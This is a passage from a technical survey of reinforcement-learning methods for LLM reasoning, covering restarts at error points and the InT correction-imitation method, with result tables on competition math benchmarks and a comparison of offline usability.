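Samanta and colleagues also checked where the OLMo model restarted on these programming tasks, using Claude Opus 4.5 to locate the true error. About half of the restarts came at or before the error. At least one of the four new endings succeeded in 28.7% of those cases, compared with 16.3% when the restart came later and left the error in the text. Restarting too early wastes some tokens on redoing correct steps. If the restart comes too late, the new endings have to recover from the error, which is harder but still possible, and the zero weight on the beginning keeps training from rewarding the error.

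### Supplying the step that was missing

A restart helps only if the model sometimes writes a better step when it tries again, and penalties have the same limitation. Suppose that at some point in a solution the model takes one wrong step 90% of the time, another 9.9% and the right step 0.1%. If penalties removed the first mistake completely and left the ratio between the other two steps unchanged, the right step's probability would rise to only 1%. With plain gradient steps it would end up lower, because the more likely alternative gains more. Imitating the right step works far better, raising its probability from 0.1% to about 12% in three updates of size one, but it requires someone to supply that step first.

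*InT* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the missing step matters, using 334 competition problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all 128 attempts. The model compared a failed attempt with a reference solution, identified the first wrong step and proposed one step to replace it. It then continued from several points without seeing the reference solution.

| Text the model continued from | Problems solved | Success rate |
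|---|---|---|
| The problem alone | 40 of 334 | 0.098% |
| The steps before the error | 31 of 334 | 0.073% |
| Those steps and the original error | 29 of 334 | 0.071% |
| Those steps and the proposed correction | 80 of 334 | 1.56% |
| The same, but with a correction proposed without the reference solution | 47 of 334 | 0.171% |

(The paper gives 32 continuations per problem, but 40 solved problems would then mean a rate of at least 0.37%, so the rates must cover more continuations than that.)

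Removing the wrong step made almost no difference, because the model then made the same mistake or another one. Supplying a correction multiplied the success rate by about 22. Most of this effect depended on the reference solution. A larger model from the same family proposed better corrections, which solved 101 problems.

Intervention Training (InT) turns these corrections into training data. Yang, Bai and colleagues collected about 4,500 problems that the model had never solved in 64 or 128 attempts. Most had human-written reference solutions, and Gemini generated the rest. The researchers discarded corrections that gave away the final answer or from which none of 32 continuations succeeded, which left 1,076 problems. They then trained the model to imitate the beginning of its own failed attempt followed by the correction, and afterwards trained it with ordinary GRPO.

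Of 235 problems, the model later solved 202 after imitating the beginning of a failed attempt and the correction, but 162 after imitating the correction alone. A model that learns only the correction may start its next attempt differently and never reach the point where the correction applies. Imitating the successful ending as well reduced the number to 111, perhaps because the model then explores fewer ways to finish. This is direct evidence that the beginning of a failed attempt can be worth imitating, at least with a correction attached.

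The next table shows results after reinforcement learning. The scores are for single attempts, except on AMO-Bench and Apex Shortlist, which use pass@8.

| Training | IMO-AnswerBench | HMMT Nov 2025 | AMO-Bench | Apex Shortlist | Training problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.7 | 41.6 | 26.2 | 20.8 | 5.5 |
| GRPO | 23.5 | 46.5 | 35.2 | 22.7 | 13.5 |
| Imitating reference solutions, then GRPO | 11.6 | 27.5 | 25.2 | 20.5 | 19.1 |
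| InT, then GRPO | 25.6 | 49.8 | 36.2 | 28.2 | 28.8 |

InT more than doubled GRPO's score on the hard training problems, but its advantage on new problems is smaller. InT leads GRPO by 5.5 points in the paper's overall average, which includes the training problems, and by 3.0 points over the four tests alone. InT's 14-point gain on IMO-AnswerBench is measured from the untrained model, and GRPO alone gains almost 12 points. That test had 40 problems, so InT's lead over GRPO there is less than one problem.

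Training the model to imitate the reference solutions directly lowered its average on the four tests. Yang, Bai and colleagues attribute this to the many tokens in human solutions to which the model assigns low probability, and say that learning them disrupts its existing reasoning. In InT, a correction is usually under 200 tokens and attempts average nearly 7,000, so almost all the text the model imitates is its own.

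### Which of these can stay offline

The methods differ in how much new text they need and in what happens when they misplace the error.

| Method | New sampling | How it locates the error | Use with a fixed store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy filter | None | Assumes that errors occur where the model is unsure | Possible, but tested only on recent attempts |
| ResRL | None | Doesn't locate it; needs a correct attempt at the same problem | Possible, but tested only on fresh attempts |
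| Setlur and colleagues | Continuations from every step, once | Lowest estimated chance of success | Yes, once the pairs exist |
| SRPO | New endings throughout training | The model reads its own attempt | No |
| InT | A correction and 32 continuations per failure, once | The model compares its attempt with a reference solution | Yes for the imitation stage, but GRPO follows |

The two selection rules are the easiest to use with a fixed set of stored attempts, since the model needs to read each attempt only once. But entropy and hidden states change during training, so a trainer would have to either recompute the weights on every pass or keep weights that describe an older model. ResRL also can't be used on problems where every stored attempt failed, which is where InT is most useful.

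Locating the error incorrectly does more harm in InT than in SRPO. InT trains the model to imitate the retained beginning, including any mistake it overlooked there, whereas SRPO gives that beginning no weight. The check on continuations catches few of these cases. If the model recovers from an overlooked mistake only 10% of the time, there is still about a 97% chance that at least one of 32 continuations will succeed, which keeps the flawed beginning in the training data.

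A trainer could use restarts offline by sampling new endings once and adding them to the stored data. The endings would share their beginning word for word, which isolates the choice that mattered without labelling afterwards. But the penalties on the failed endings could then grow without bound, so an offline version of SRPO would need the same limits as any other offline method.
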